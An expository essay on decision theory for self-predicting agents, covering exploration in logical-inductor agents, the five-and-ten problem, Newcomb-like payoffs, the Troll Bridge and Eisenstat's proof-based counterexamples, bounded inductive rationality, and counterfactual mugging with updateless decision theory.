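*What Would I Do* (Garrabrant, 2020), a short talk on algorithms that predict themselves, explains where the randomness comes from when the program contains no coin toss. One such program goes left if it gives "I go left" a probability below one half, and right otherwise. If the price of that sentence kept falling below 50 cents, a trader could buy it each time and at least double its money. If the price kept rising well above 50 cents, a trader could profit by selling. So the price settles at 50 cents, and no efficient trader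 can tell which way the program will go. With ε in place of one half, the program goes left with probability ε. The choices aren't like independent coin tosses, though. In the comments, Garrabrant said the program might go left many times in a row and still be unpredictable.

Suppose the agent has settled on the $5 because a rich trader holds the expected payoff of the $10 near zero. When the price of "A_n = 10" falls below ε, the agent takes the $10, and the trader's bets settle at a loss. This keeps happening for as long as the trader keeps betting, so eventually it can no longer hold the expected payoff down. The expected payoff of the $10 rises to about $10, and from then on the agent takes the $5 only to explore.

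Garrabrant showed that the agent comes to take the $10 in all but a proportion ε of rounds. More exactly, the lower density of the $5 rounds is at most ε, so the running share of these rounds keeps returning to ε or less, or arbitrarily close to it. If ε is 0.01 and the share settles there, the agent earns an average of $9.95 a round.

All this depends on the agent not predicting when it will explore. Suppose it took the $10 on every hundredth day and otherwise followed its expectations. A trader can work out which days those are and bet against the $10 only on the other days, when its bets are void. The agent would then take the $5 on 99 days out of 100, despite having taken the $10 many times. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same failure in terms of learning. An agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat that situation as a different case, and so never apply what it learned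 from exploring.

At the talk, Ben Pace asked whether it was awful that an agent needed such an edge case to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed, but called exploration the best thing available against spurious counterfactuals. One reader of the transcript pointed out that people predict the results of many actions they never try, and explained this by saying that people assume the world runs on simple rules. Without that assumption, nobody can rule out that diving into a sewer brings a reward, and finding out means running some experiments that fail.

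### Being expected to take the $5

In some problems the experiments themselves mislead the agent. Garrabrant's example pays the agent for the bill it takes and, much more generously, for being expected to take the $5. Leaving out a scaling factor, the payoff is

U = A + 100p,

where p is the agent's own probability, before it acts, that it will take the $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does.

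An agent that always took the $5 would come to expect this of itself, so p would approach 1 and its payoff would approach 105, while an agent that always took the $10 would end up with 10. But p is already fixed in any single round, and whatever its value, taking the $10 yields 5 more than taking the $5. With ε at 0.01, the two habits compare as follows.

| Habit | p | Payoff in rounds with the $5 | Payoff in rounds with the $10 | Average payoff |
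|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 except when exploring | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| Takes the $10 except when exploring | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

An agent with the first habit rarely takes the $10, but when it does, it finds that the $10 pays better, so it takes the $10 more often. This lowers p and both payoffs, but the $10 still pays 5 more than the $5 at every value of p. The agent ends up with the second habit and has no evidence that it made a mistake, because its trials of the $5 pay only 6.

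The trials mislead the agent because p can't change in response to them. Exploration works only if the agent can't foresee it, and here the agent's own forecast determines the reward. A much stronger predictor that could foresee the exploration would reward each trial of the $5 and punish each trial of the $10, so the agent could learn that the $5 is better.

More ordinary learning agents have the same limitation. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learners, which learn an estimated value for each action from the rewards they receive. They proved that in Newcomb-like settings such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking the $10 is ratifiable, but always taking the $5 is not, because an agent expected to take the $5 would get 110 by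 taking the $10.

People disagree about whether the agent is at fault. Philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would say that it chooses correctly in every round and that the set-up rewards something other than correct choices. That defence doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to make money, since a program that always takes the $5 earns about ten times as much.

Garrabrant's post describes the same decline in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the rounds in which the agent defects to explore, so it cooperates in them, and the agent does better by defecting. The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well, which leaves both worse off than when they started, but the agent regards the opponent's change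 as independent of its own choices.

Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example. An agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A single theft committed as an experiment might go well, because the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may not think one anomaly is worth punishing, but an agent that routinely stole would not get the job.

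In all three cases, an action taken at random has different effects from the same action taken predictably, because someone else responds to what they expect the agent to do. Exploration measures the effects of the random action, but the agent uses that measurement to choose its predictable actions. This does no harm when the agent is simply choosing between the two bills, because nothing there responds to expectations.

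*Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, considers the remedy of exploring in a way that other players can predict. If the agent's own inductor can also predict the exploration, its conditional expectations for the other actions become unreliable again. And an agent that predictably cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma invites the other player to defect. The post therefore proposes exploring whole policies, such as "cooperate slightly more often than I expect the other player to". An inductor that has run for only a short time would choose the policy, and one that has run for longer would carry it out. The short-running inductor would then fail to predict the exploration, but other players who had thought for longer could predict it. The post leaves open how long the first inductor should run, since one stopped too soon may choose a foolish policy.

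### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a fixed rate never stops making deliberate mistakes. Its designer might lower the rate over time, but if it falls too fast, a misleading trader survives.

*Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes the conflict, based on an idea of Garrabrant's. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, it explores only once in expectation over all time. A wealthy trader can then keep a good action looking bad forever, because its bets settle only finitely many times. A rate of 1/n looks better because it approaches zero, yet the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent explores infinitely often.

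But a trader can choose to bet against the $10 only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1, so the trader is safe again. In the comments on his 2020 talk, Garrabrant showed that the agent may then never explore on such days at all. A second trader keeps the price of "A_n = 10" just above the exploration threshold, so the exploring line of the program never runs. Its shares turn out worthless, but for each share it buys per day, it pays only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or about a dollar in total. With a fixed exploration rate ε, it would lose at least ε a day forever and run out of money.

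The remedy is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Only efficiently computable traders take part in the market, so only efficiently computable sets matter. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight w(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On day n the agent explores with probability

Σ w(X) / k, summed over the sets X that contain n, where n is the k-th element of X.

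The total exploration on each set X is at least w(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The exploration rate on each set falls to zero, and so does the sum of these rates over all the sets.

A 2018 post, *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration*, describes a gap in the obvious proof that this works. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent explored only finitely often on some set of days, the market would still price "the agent explores today" at roughly 1/k on the k-th of those days. A trader could sell one share each time, collecting an unlimited sum and paying nothing out after the last exploration. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

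This argument assumes that the trader soon learns whether each share pays. If the news takes very long, the trader's possible debts grow without limit, and it no longer counts as exploiting the market. If it waits for news before it sells again, it may sell on so few days that its income stays finite. According to an update in the comments, the proof still works if the news comes promptly enough on some efficiently computable selection of the days, and the post is now deprecated.

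Exploring less often raises the agent's average for the two bills from $9.95 to $10. It doesn't help with the Newcomb-like payoff, where rare trials are as misleading as frequent ones. Nor does it make exploration safe when a single trial can do permanent damage. *Musings on Exploration*, a polemical post from April 2018, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's source code with random bits. An agent that tries every action infinitely often is bound to do these things. The post predicts that a capable agent will delete its exploration step for this reason, and argues that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the knowledge than it loses by exploring. The post acknowledges that such an agent may never try a harmless action that it wrongly believes is dangerous.

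Two replies in the comments partly answer the objection. According to the first, an agent that could recognise what exploration does for it would have a reason to keep exploring. According to the second, an inductor learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, whose choices it can simulate. An agent facing the bills only once could then learn from those simpler agents, and few agents in the series would have to make the dangerous mistake. The post's author responded that the standard agent would still explore infinitely often.

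### Testing what a hypothesis promises

The inductor agent explores to improve its estimates for actions it doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves out those estimates. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each, the agent chooses an option and gives a single estimate of the reward it will receive. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

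The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that also produce an option and a number in each round. The option is the hypothesis's recommendation and the number is its promise. To test a hypothesis is to take the option it recommends, and its record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward minus the promise. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

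- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage.* If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Neither condition alone ensures good choices. An agent could avoid overestimating by always taking the $5 and estimating $0. It could satisfy coverage by always estimating the highest possible reward, because it would then never reject anything, whichever actions it took.

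Together, these conditions determine which bill the agent takes. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $10. Whenever the agent tests it, the agent receives exactly $10, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent therefore estimates at least $10. By the first condition it must earn $10 on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

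The paper constructs such an agent, which holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round. The allowance might be 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n, which adds up to infinity over all rounds for each hypothesis, while the total paid out per round shrinks to zero.

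Suppose the first two hypotheses recommend the $5 and promise $5, the third recommends the $10 and promises $10, and ties go to the earlier hypothesis. With allowances scaled up tenfold to suit the dollar amounts, the third hypothesis has saved $5.02 after 51 rounds. In round 52 it outbids the others, pays $5.02 and receives $10. From then on it has enough to bid the full $10 it promises, and the agent takes the $10 every time.

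A wealthy opponent can't prevent this the way the rich trader did in the prediction market. A hypothesis makes promises only about its own recommendation, so it can't bet that the $10 is worthless. It can keep the agent from taking the $10 only by promising more for the $5 than the $5 brings. It then loses money whenever it wins, so even a starting fortune of $99 would eventually run out.

The paper rejects a simpler scheme, in which an agent tries several policies and follows whichever earned the most on average. Under this scheme, a good policy can look bad if the agent happens to test it in rounds where every option is poor. This is why the agent needs estimates. A promise adjusts for the quality of the round, because a good hypothesis promises little in a poor one.

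Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main theorems.

1. An algorithm of this kind exists for any sequence of problems, and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.
2. The agent can't be as cheap to compute as its hypotheses, given that it repeatedly faces a real choice and estimates less than the maximum reward. Otherwise one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum. The agent would reject it infinitely often without ever testing it.
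3. If in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least some computable amount, its average reward is in the long run at least the average of those amounts.
4. The same holds for the average value of an option whose payoffs are unpredictable to an agent with limited computing power. If one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi and another pays 0.6, the agent learns to take the 0.6.
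5. When two such agents play each other, their play can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed strategy.

The fifth theorem shows that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. The proof arranges the tests so that a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a high reward is tested only in rounds when the other player also defects, and the reward falls short of the prediction. But the theorem doesn't predict cooperation, since it also allows play very close to constant defection.

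The paper's main example about untaken options is a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picked the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it took, the other would be better. The new agent learns to take the first option. The second would then have paid 1, but no condition refers to that amount.

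Researchers who study learning often judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it received and what a better choice would have brought. An agent that randomises can keep its average regret low even against a predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require low regret, partly because independent randomness may be unavailable and partly because low regret can mean low reward. In one of their examples, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 gives p/4 more, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4.

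With the Newcomb-like payoff A + 100p, taking the $5 guarantees 105 if an outside predictor always forecasts the choice correctly, so by the third theorem the agent learns to take it. The paper likewise concludes that the agent leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. But if the agent can read p before it chooses, and p does not respond to its choice in that round, taking the $10 guarantees 10 + 100p. The agent must earn at least that on average, so it takes the $10 almost always, as the exploring inductor does.

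The theory also doesn't prevent irreversible mistakes. If a hypothesis predicts a great reward for launching the arsenal, the agent will launch it to test the hypothesis. Like the inductor's guarantees, the theory's results hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that a logical inductor with pseudo-random exploration could be used to build one of their agents, and they leave open whether their conditions could be strengthened to make the agent's beliefs coherent as well.

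### Beliefs that only acting can supply

The inductor agent's beliefs were already good in the narrow sense, and exploration solves the problem for the plain pair of bills by changing the decision rule. But the new rule works through the agent's beliefs, because it leads the market to price the $10 correctly, and the agent then compares expected payoffs as before. This gives some support to the view that the problem is one of logical uncertainty, although the market obtained the missing belief from the agent's actions.

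With the payoff A + 100p, the agent's estimates are right. Taking the $10 brings 5 more than taking the $5 at every value of p, so a more accurate estimate would lead to the same choice. An agent that compared whole policies by their payoffs after p had adjusted to them would take the $5 and collect 105. If 105 is the better result, the first agent's only fault is its decision rule.

Oesterheld and colleagues change both the agent's beliefs and its decision rule. Their agent learns to take the $10 without assigning probabilities to sentences, so it has no probabilities conditional on a false sentence. This is evidence against the broad reading of logical uncertainty, at least as an account of what an agent needs when it can face the same choice repeatedly.

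## An agent whose payoff depends on whether its reasoning is consistent

The chicken rule and exploration both protect an agent in the basic five-and-ten problem by giving it a reason to act that is unrelated to the payoffs. In some other problems, the payoff depends on whether the agent acts for such a reason, and an agent with the chicken rule can then prove that the better action would be disastrous.

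### A bill that is worthless if the agent provably leaves it

Fallenstein built an example for the provability-logic agent. This agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the outcome it is considering. If we replace Fallenstein's ranked outcomes with dollar amounts, action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays nothing.

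Since PA is sound, a program that took action 1 without any reasoning would collect $10. The provability-logic agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

Let Z be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing". Suppose that PA proves Z and that the agent takes action 1. The search stops at $5 at the latest, because PA easily proves that action 2 brings $5. So the agent takes action 1 only because PA proved that action 1 brings $10 or $5. Together with Z, either result implies that the agent doesn't take action 1, so PA proves that it doesn't, and action 1 then brings nothing. Z is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Z. If the agent still took action 1, it would get nothing, which happens only if PA has proved that the agent doesn't take action 1. That would be false, and PA proves no falsehoods, so the agent takes action 2.

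This agent's search order still gives it the protection of the chicken rule. PA does not prove that the agent rejects action 1, so PA has models in which the agent takes it. These models are non-standard, and their extra "numbers" can encode "proofs" that are not finite texts. The agent judges action 1 only by these models, each of which contains such a "proof" that the agent does not take action 1 and gives a payoff of zero.

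Fallenstein asked whether this matters, since every agent fails at some problem designed against it. Suppose a universe rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. The agent can't prove the payoff of either action, so it takes a default action, and its designer can tell from the missing proofs that it may choose badly. In Fallenstein's example the designer can't tell this way, because the agent finds exactly one provable payoff for each action. The argument applies only to agents that search for proofs in PA, but one can write a corresponding problem for an agent that uses a stronger theory.

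### Ten dollars if arithmetic is consistent

Sam Eisenstat's example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, makes the payoff depend directly on PA:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise:           return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
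```

PA is consistent, so a program that simply returned 1 would get 10. But A returns 2. To see why, let T be PA plus the axiom "A returns 1 and U does not return 0".

1. U would return 0 if A returned 1 and PA were inconsistent. So T proves that PA is consistent.
2. A returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So T proves that PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and read A's code. So T proves that PA also proves "A = 1".
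4. By lines 2 and 3, PA proves that A returns 1 and U returns 10, which includes T's extra axiom. T then adds nothing to PA, and since PA is consistent, T is too.
5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.

So T is inconsistent, which means PA refutes the extra axiom, i.e. it proves "A = 1 → U = 0". PA can't also prove "A = 1 → U = 10", because A would then return 1 and PA would have proved two different payoffs for an action that A does take. The search therefore fails, and A returns 2.

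### Short proofs as a guide to what would happen

Eisenstat offered this universe as a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's. Garrabrant conjectured that if "φ → ψ" has a short proof, and "φ → not ψ" has only much longer proofs or none, then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. With the plain bills, the conjecture gives a sensible answer, because "A = 10 → U = 10" follows from two lines of U's code, while a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing has to go through the agent's own reasoning.

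In Eisenstat's universe, PA proves that action 1 brings 0 and has no proof of any length that it doesn't. In a non-standard model in which PA is inconsistent, A's search trivially succeeds, and A takes action 1 and receives 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if A had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Most people would expect A to receive 10, or would at least be unsure.

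Because intuitions about such strange cases could be dismissed as worthless, Eisenstat examined the proof itself. It supposes that A takes action 1 and infers that A's proof search must have succeeded. This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. In a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one cuts the arrows leading into a variable before working out the effect of setting it, so that the change can affect only what comes later. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good equivalent of this cut for logic.

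The example also works if A searches only proofs of length at most n. The length of the proof that action 1 brings 0 grows only in proportion to log n. PA can now also prove that action 1 brings 10, because running A shows that it returns 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. That proof must be longer than n, since A would otherwise have found it and returned 1. The misleading proof that action 1 brings 0 is therefore far shorter, and the conjecture relies on this comparison.

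*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, based on a "distance" defined by proof length, but according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which gives well-defined answers to questions about impossible worlds. This addresses the objection that such questions have no answer, but not Eisenstat's objection that proof lengths give the wrong answer.

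The conjecture is also linked to logical uncertainty. *an approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the demski prior* starts from Demski's method of drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. If "φ → ψ" has a simple proof, the method will probably accept the few simple truths the proof needs before it reaches ψ. If it has also accepted φ, it must then accept ψ, so ψ is likely to have a high probability given φ. In Eisenstat's universe, a prior like this would probably favour the payoff of 0.

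### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) retells Eisenstat's example as a story and extends it to other agents. An agent can cross a river by a bridge or by wading, which is safe but less pleasant. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the version for proof-searching agents, the payoff for crossing the bridge is 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and the payoff for staying off the bridge is 0.

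Demski's agent compares every payoff it can prove for either action. A simpler agent is enough to illustrate the argument. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves D.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10.
4. PA can check that proof and read the agent's code, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
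5. From D, PA proves that the payoff is −10. From line 3, it proves that the payoff is 10. So PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that D is true if PA proves it.
8. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves D.
9. PA is in fact consistent, so it doesn't also prove that crossing brings 10. The agent stays off the bridge.

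A commenter pointed out that Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. In the order above, line 7 no longer depends on that supposition, so the theorem applies.

The same reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. If the agent crossed whenever it found no useful proof, line 3 would fail. Demski answered that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default. He also thought it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default.

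Demski found it strange that this agent was certain the bridge would have exploded if it had crossed. He did not blame it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent.

### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk, so not crossing is harder to justify. Demski's version crosses at once if P(cross) = 0, stays at once if P(stay) = 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, staying if they tie. The first two rules are the probabilistic form of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

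The argument assumes that the agent assigns probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. Suppose that PA proves D. Then the agent's expected payoff conditional on crossing is −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying. So it crosses only if P(cross) = 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. D is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves D. The agent is certain of D and stays.

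Demski's agent stays whatever the size of the loss from an explosion, because it assigns zero probability to a safe crossing. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk should cross unless it assigned a safe crossing a probability below about one in ten million.

Demski claimed that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one; it does not have to be omniscient. A commenter objected that an agent with limited time might cross because it was 99% confident and had not seen the proof. The step from "PA proves D" to "the agent believes D" would then fail. Demski replied that Critch's theorem for limited proof searches should justify this step, given some further assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes those assumptions a little easier to meet. Critch required that the length of the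 proof needed to check another proof inside the system grow at most linearly, and the 2026 paper shows that polynomial growth is enough. This helps with agents that search for proofs, but an agent that mixes proofs with guesses still needs a separate argument.

Exploration does not get the agent across either. Demski connected the chicken rule to exploration in small steps. An agent can take an action because it has proved that it won't, because the action has probability zero, because its probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε. None of these is a good reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores. If PA proves that crossing brings −10, the agent crosses only to explore or because P(cross) = 0, so the Löbian argument still applies.

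Demski claimed that an exploring agent with a logical inductor would end up the same way, though he left out the proof. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the argument and stop crossing.

A simple reinforcement learner, which doesn't use proofs, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes its experiments. But if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Demski used this example in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) to argue that in a real Troll Bridge problem, the agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that it could have crossed safely.

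### Is refusing a mistake?

Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One explained its reasoning informally. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so have proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge blows up. Another commenter argued that the agent understands what kind of agent it is, since anyone who knew its source code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

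Demski compared the reasoning to a mistake in chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. In later discussion, Demski conceded that a move that looks dumb for independent reasons can be fair evidence that the player's next moves will be dumb too. He still rejected circular reasoning in which the move looks dumb only because bad moves would follow, and those bad moves are expected only because the move is dumb.

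Demski could imagine deciding that the proof-searching agent is not reasoning in such a circle. It can never know that crossing is safe, which is an independent reason to think it would cross only if its reasoning had failed. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is allowed to take risks, so he thought its certainty was plainly wrong. He said some defenders of proof-based agents find it perfectly sensible for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent, and he considered this the crux.

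One commenter comes close to settling the matter. They thought the agent's conditional beliefs were right for someone watching the agent but wrong for the agent to use when deciding. An observer who sees the agent cross learns something about its logic, but crossing doesn't make that logic any worse. D is true because the agent never crosses, so the objection is to how the agent uses D. With the tiny loss, the defence of refusing to cross looks weak, because the agent gives up 10 to avoid a risk it has no independent reason to think is large.

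### Ways across

The argument works only if the agent acts on the proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that would defy a proof of this kind. This agent's code does not imply "If PA proves D, then D is true", so PA has no Löbian proof of D for the agent to defy. The agent crosses because it already expected crossing to be good. Its designer still has to specify which proofs it should defy, since an agent that defied every proof of danger would soon come to harm.

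A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would also stop before most of its beliefs had become reliable.

*passing troll bridge* (2018) changes the logical inductor instead. In its version, a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion pays 0 and staying pays 0.5. A wealthy trader, the "enforcer", buys shares in the good results of crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected payoff of crossing above 0.505, so the agent crosses. When the agent is not exploring, the crossing succeeds, and the enforcer profits because its shares pay a dollar each.

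In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of D would overcome the enforcer. Once the prover has published a theorem, betting on it carries no risk, so the inductor's budget limits no longer restrain such bets. A trader can then buy enough shares to outweigh all the others. The agent comes to believe D and stays, so a proof of D implies D, as Löb's theorem requires. The post therefore caps the number of shares a trader may buy or sell according to its wealth. The enforcer can then outbid traders who bet on a proven theorem. Because the agent would keep crossing even if a proof of D appeared, no such proof appears.

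Two parts of this solution are uncertain. It assumes that news of successful crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. It also needs a result like gambler's ruin, that a trader who keeps making losing bets against a much richer one will almost never catch up. The post calls this result extremely likely but does not prove it. The capped market isn't a logical inductor, because some efficient traders with fast-growing bets can exploit it, but the post claims that it keeps every good property the 2016 paper proved.

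The same loophole affects Garrabrant's example of an agent that takes the $5 every day. Once the prover has published "A = 10 → U = 10", another trader can bet on it without limit and outbid the rich trader whose bets make the $10 look worthless. The post therefore calls the argument for that example invalid. It still conjectures that the right order of published theorems could make any logical inductor settle on either bill. Until someone proves this, the example is weaker evidence than it seemed that good logical probabilities can leave an agent with the $5. The loophole doesn't help when the prover can't finish U's calculation in time. A cap that lets a friendly trader outbid a proof about the bridge should also let a hostile trader outbid a proof about the $10.

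Demski objected in 2021 that loosening the agent's relationship to logic is an unprincipled way to get it to cross. Tightening that relationship improves the agent's beliefs by every ordinary standard, but the agent then stops crossing. He preferred to keep the logic strict and give the agent a separate estimate of what would happen if it crossed, which a proof of D need not change.

One could also give up Löb's theorem itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that three common assumptions about knowledge or belief are enough to derive the theorem for an agent that can form sentences about itself, and it offers two logics that avoid the theorem. These could help an agent designed around one of them, but an agent that searches for proofs in PA can't avoid the theorem this way, because provability in PA satisfies all three assumptions.

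### When more logic makes the choice worse

Better beliefs can fix one of these cases. If Eisenstat's agent also assumed that PA is consistent, it could prove that action 1 brings 10 and would take it. But a universe that depended on the consistency of this stronger theory would make the agent fail again. The agent that uses probabilities already assigns probability 1 to every theorem and still refuses to cross. If Demski is right about logical inductors, an agent may cross until it learns one more theorem. The change of beliefs in *passing troll bridge* works by letting the agent resist a proof.

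Changing the decision rule is more promising, but Demski described a catch-22. The chicken rule blocks the spurious proofs in the plain problem, but it also supplies the dumb reason for crossing that the troll punishes. An agent without the rule would be safe from this troll but vulnerable again to spurious proofs, which are much more common. If a rule held the soundness of the agent's logic fixed while comparing crossing with staying, the agent would cross, and PA would no longer prove D. Writing such a rule for agents in general would require the logical version of cutting arrows that Eisenstat found missing.

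## An agent that should ignore a fact it has computed

The agent at the troll's bridge did worse after it learned a theorem about its own behaviour. An agent can also lose money by learning an ordinary fact, if someone rewards it for what it would have done had the fact been different.

### A card worth hiding

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play only once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out what she would do.

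Suppose Alice's card is Low. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if Alice is the kind of player who shows a Low card, Bob can tell that any card she hides is High.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a Low card | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never shows her card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

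Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card. Once she holds a Low card, keeping to that plan costs her 25 cents. It would have saved her 75 cents if she had been dealt a High card, but she knows she was not.

The game is equivalent to *counterfactual mugging*, a decision problem that Nesov posted in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as follows. Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that would pay after heads gains $45 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. But once the agent has seen the coin land heads, it can only lose money by paying.

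Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays the $10 and hides the card. An agent that uses it follows the policy that looked best before its observations, where a policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. Write E₀ for the expected value according to the agent's prior, its probabilities before it observed anything. UDT then picks the policy π with the highest

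E₀(U | the agent follows π).

Dai's first version also used the prior but chose one action at a time, and Demski and colleagues give an example where it can fail. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives more than two-thirds probability to pressing red on the other try, red has the higher expected payoff on this try. It can therefore press red both times and get only $5 because it expects to press red, much as in the five-and-ten problem. Dai's revised version, used in the formula, compares "always green" with "always red" and gets the $10.

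To keep a Low card hidden, Alice has to use her prior, the probabilities she had before the deal, which must already cover whatever she might see. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

### A bit the predictor does not know

The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a version of counterfactual mugging with the two bills. Leaving out a scaling factor, the payoff is

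U = A + 100 × b × q.

Here b is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a predictor does not. The predictor is otherwise much more powerful than the agent, and q is the probability it assigns to the agent taking the $5 if b is 0. So the agent gets the reward only when b is 1, and only for what it would have done if b had been 0. If the predictor is always right, the four possible policies compare as follows.

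| Bill taken if b = 0 | Bill taken if b = 1 | Payoff when b = 0 | Payoff when b = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $5 | $10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| $5 | $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| $10 | $5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The exploring inductor agent settles on the $10 whether b is 1 or 0, and averages about 10. Taking the $10 brings 5 more than taking the $5 in both cases, because when b is 1 the reward depends on a situation the agent is not in, and when b is 0 there is no reward.

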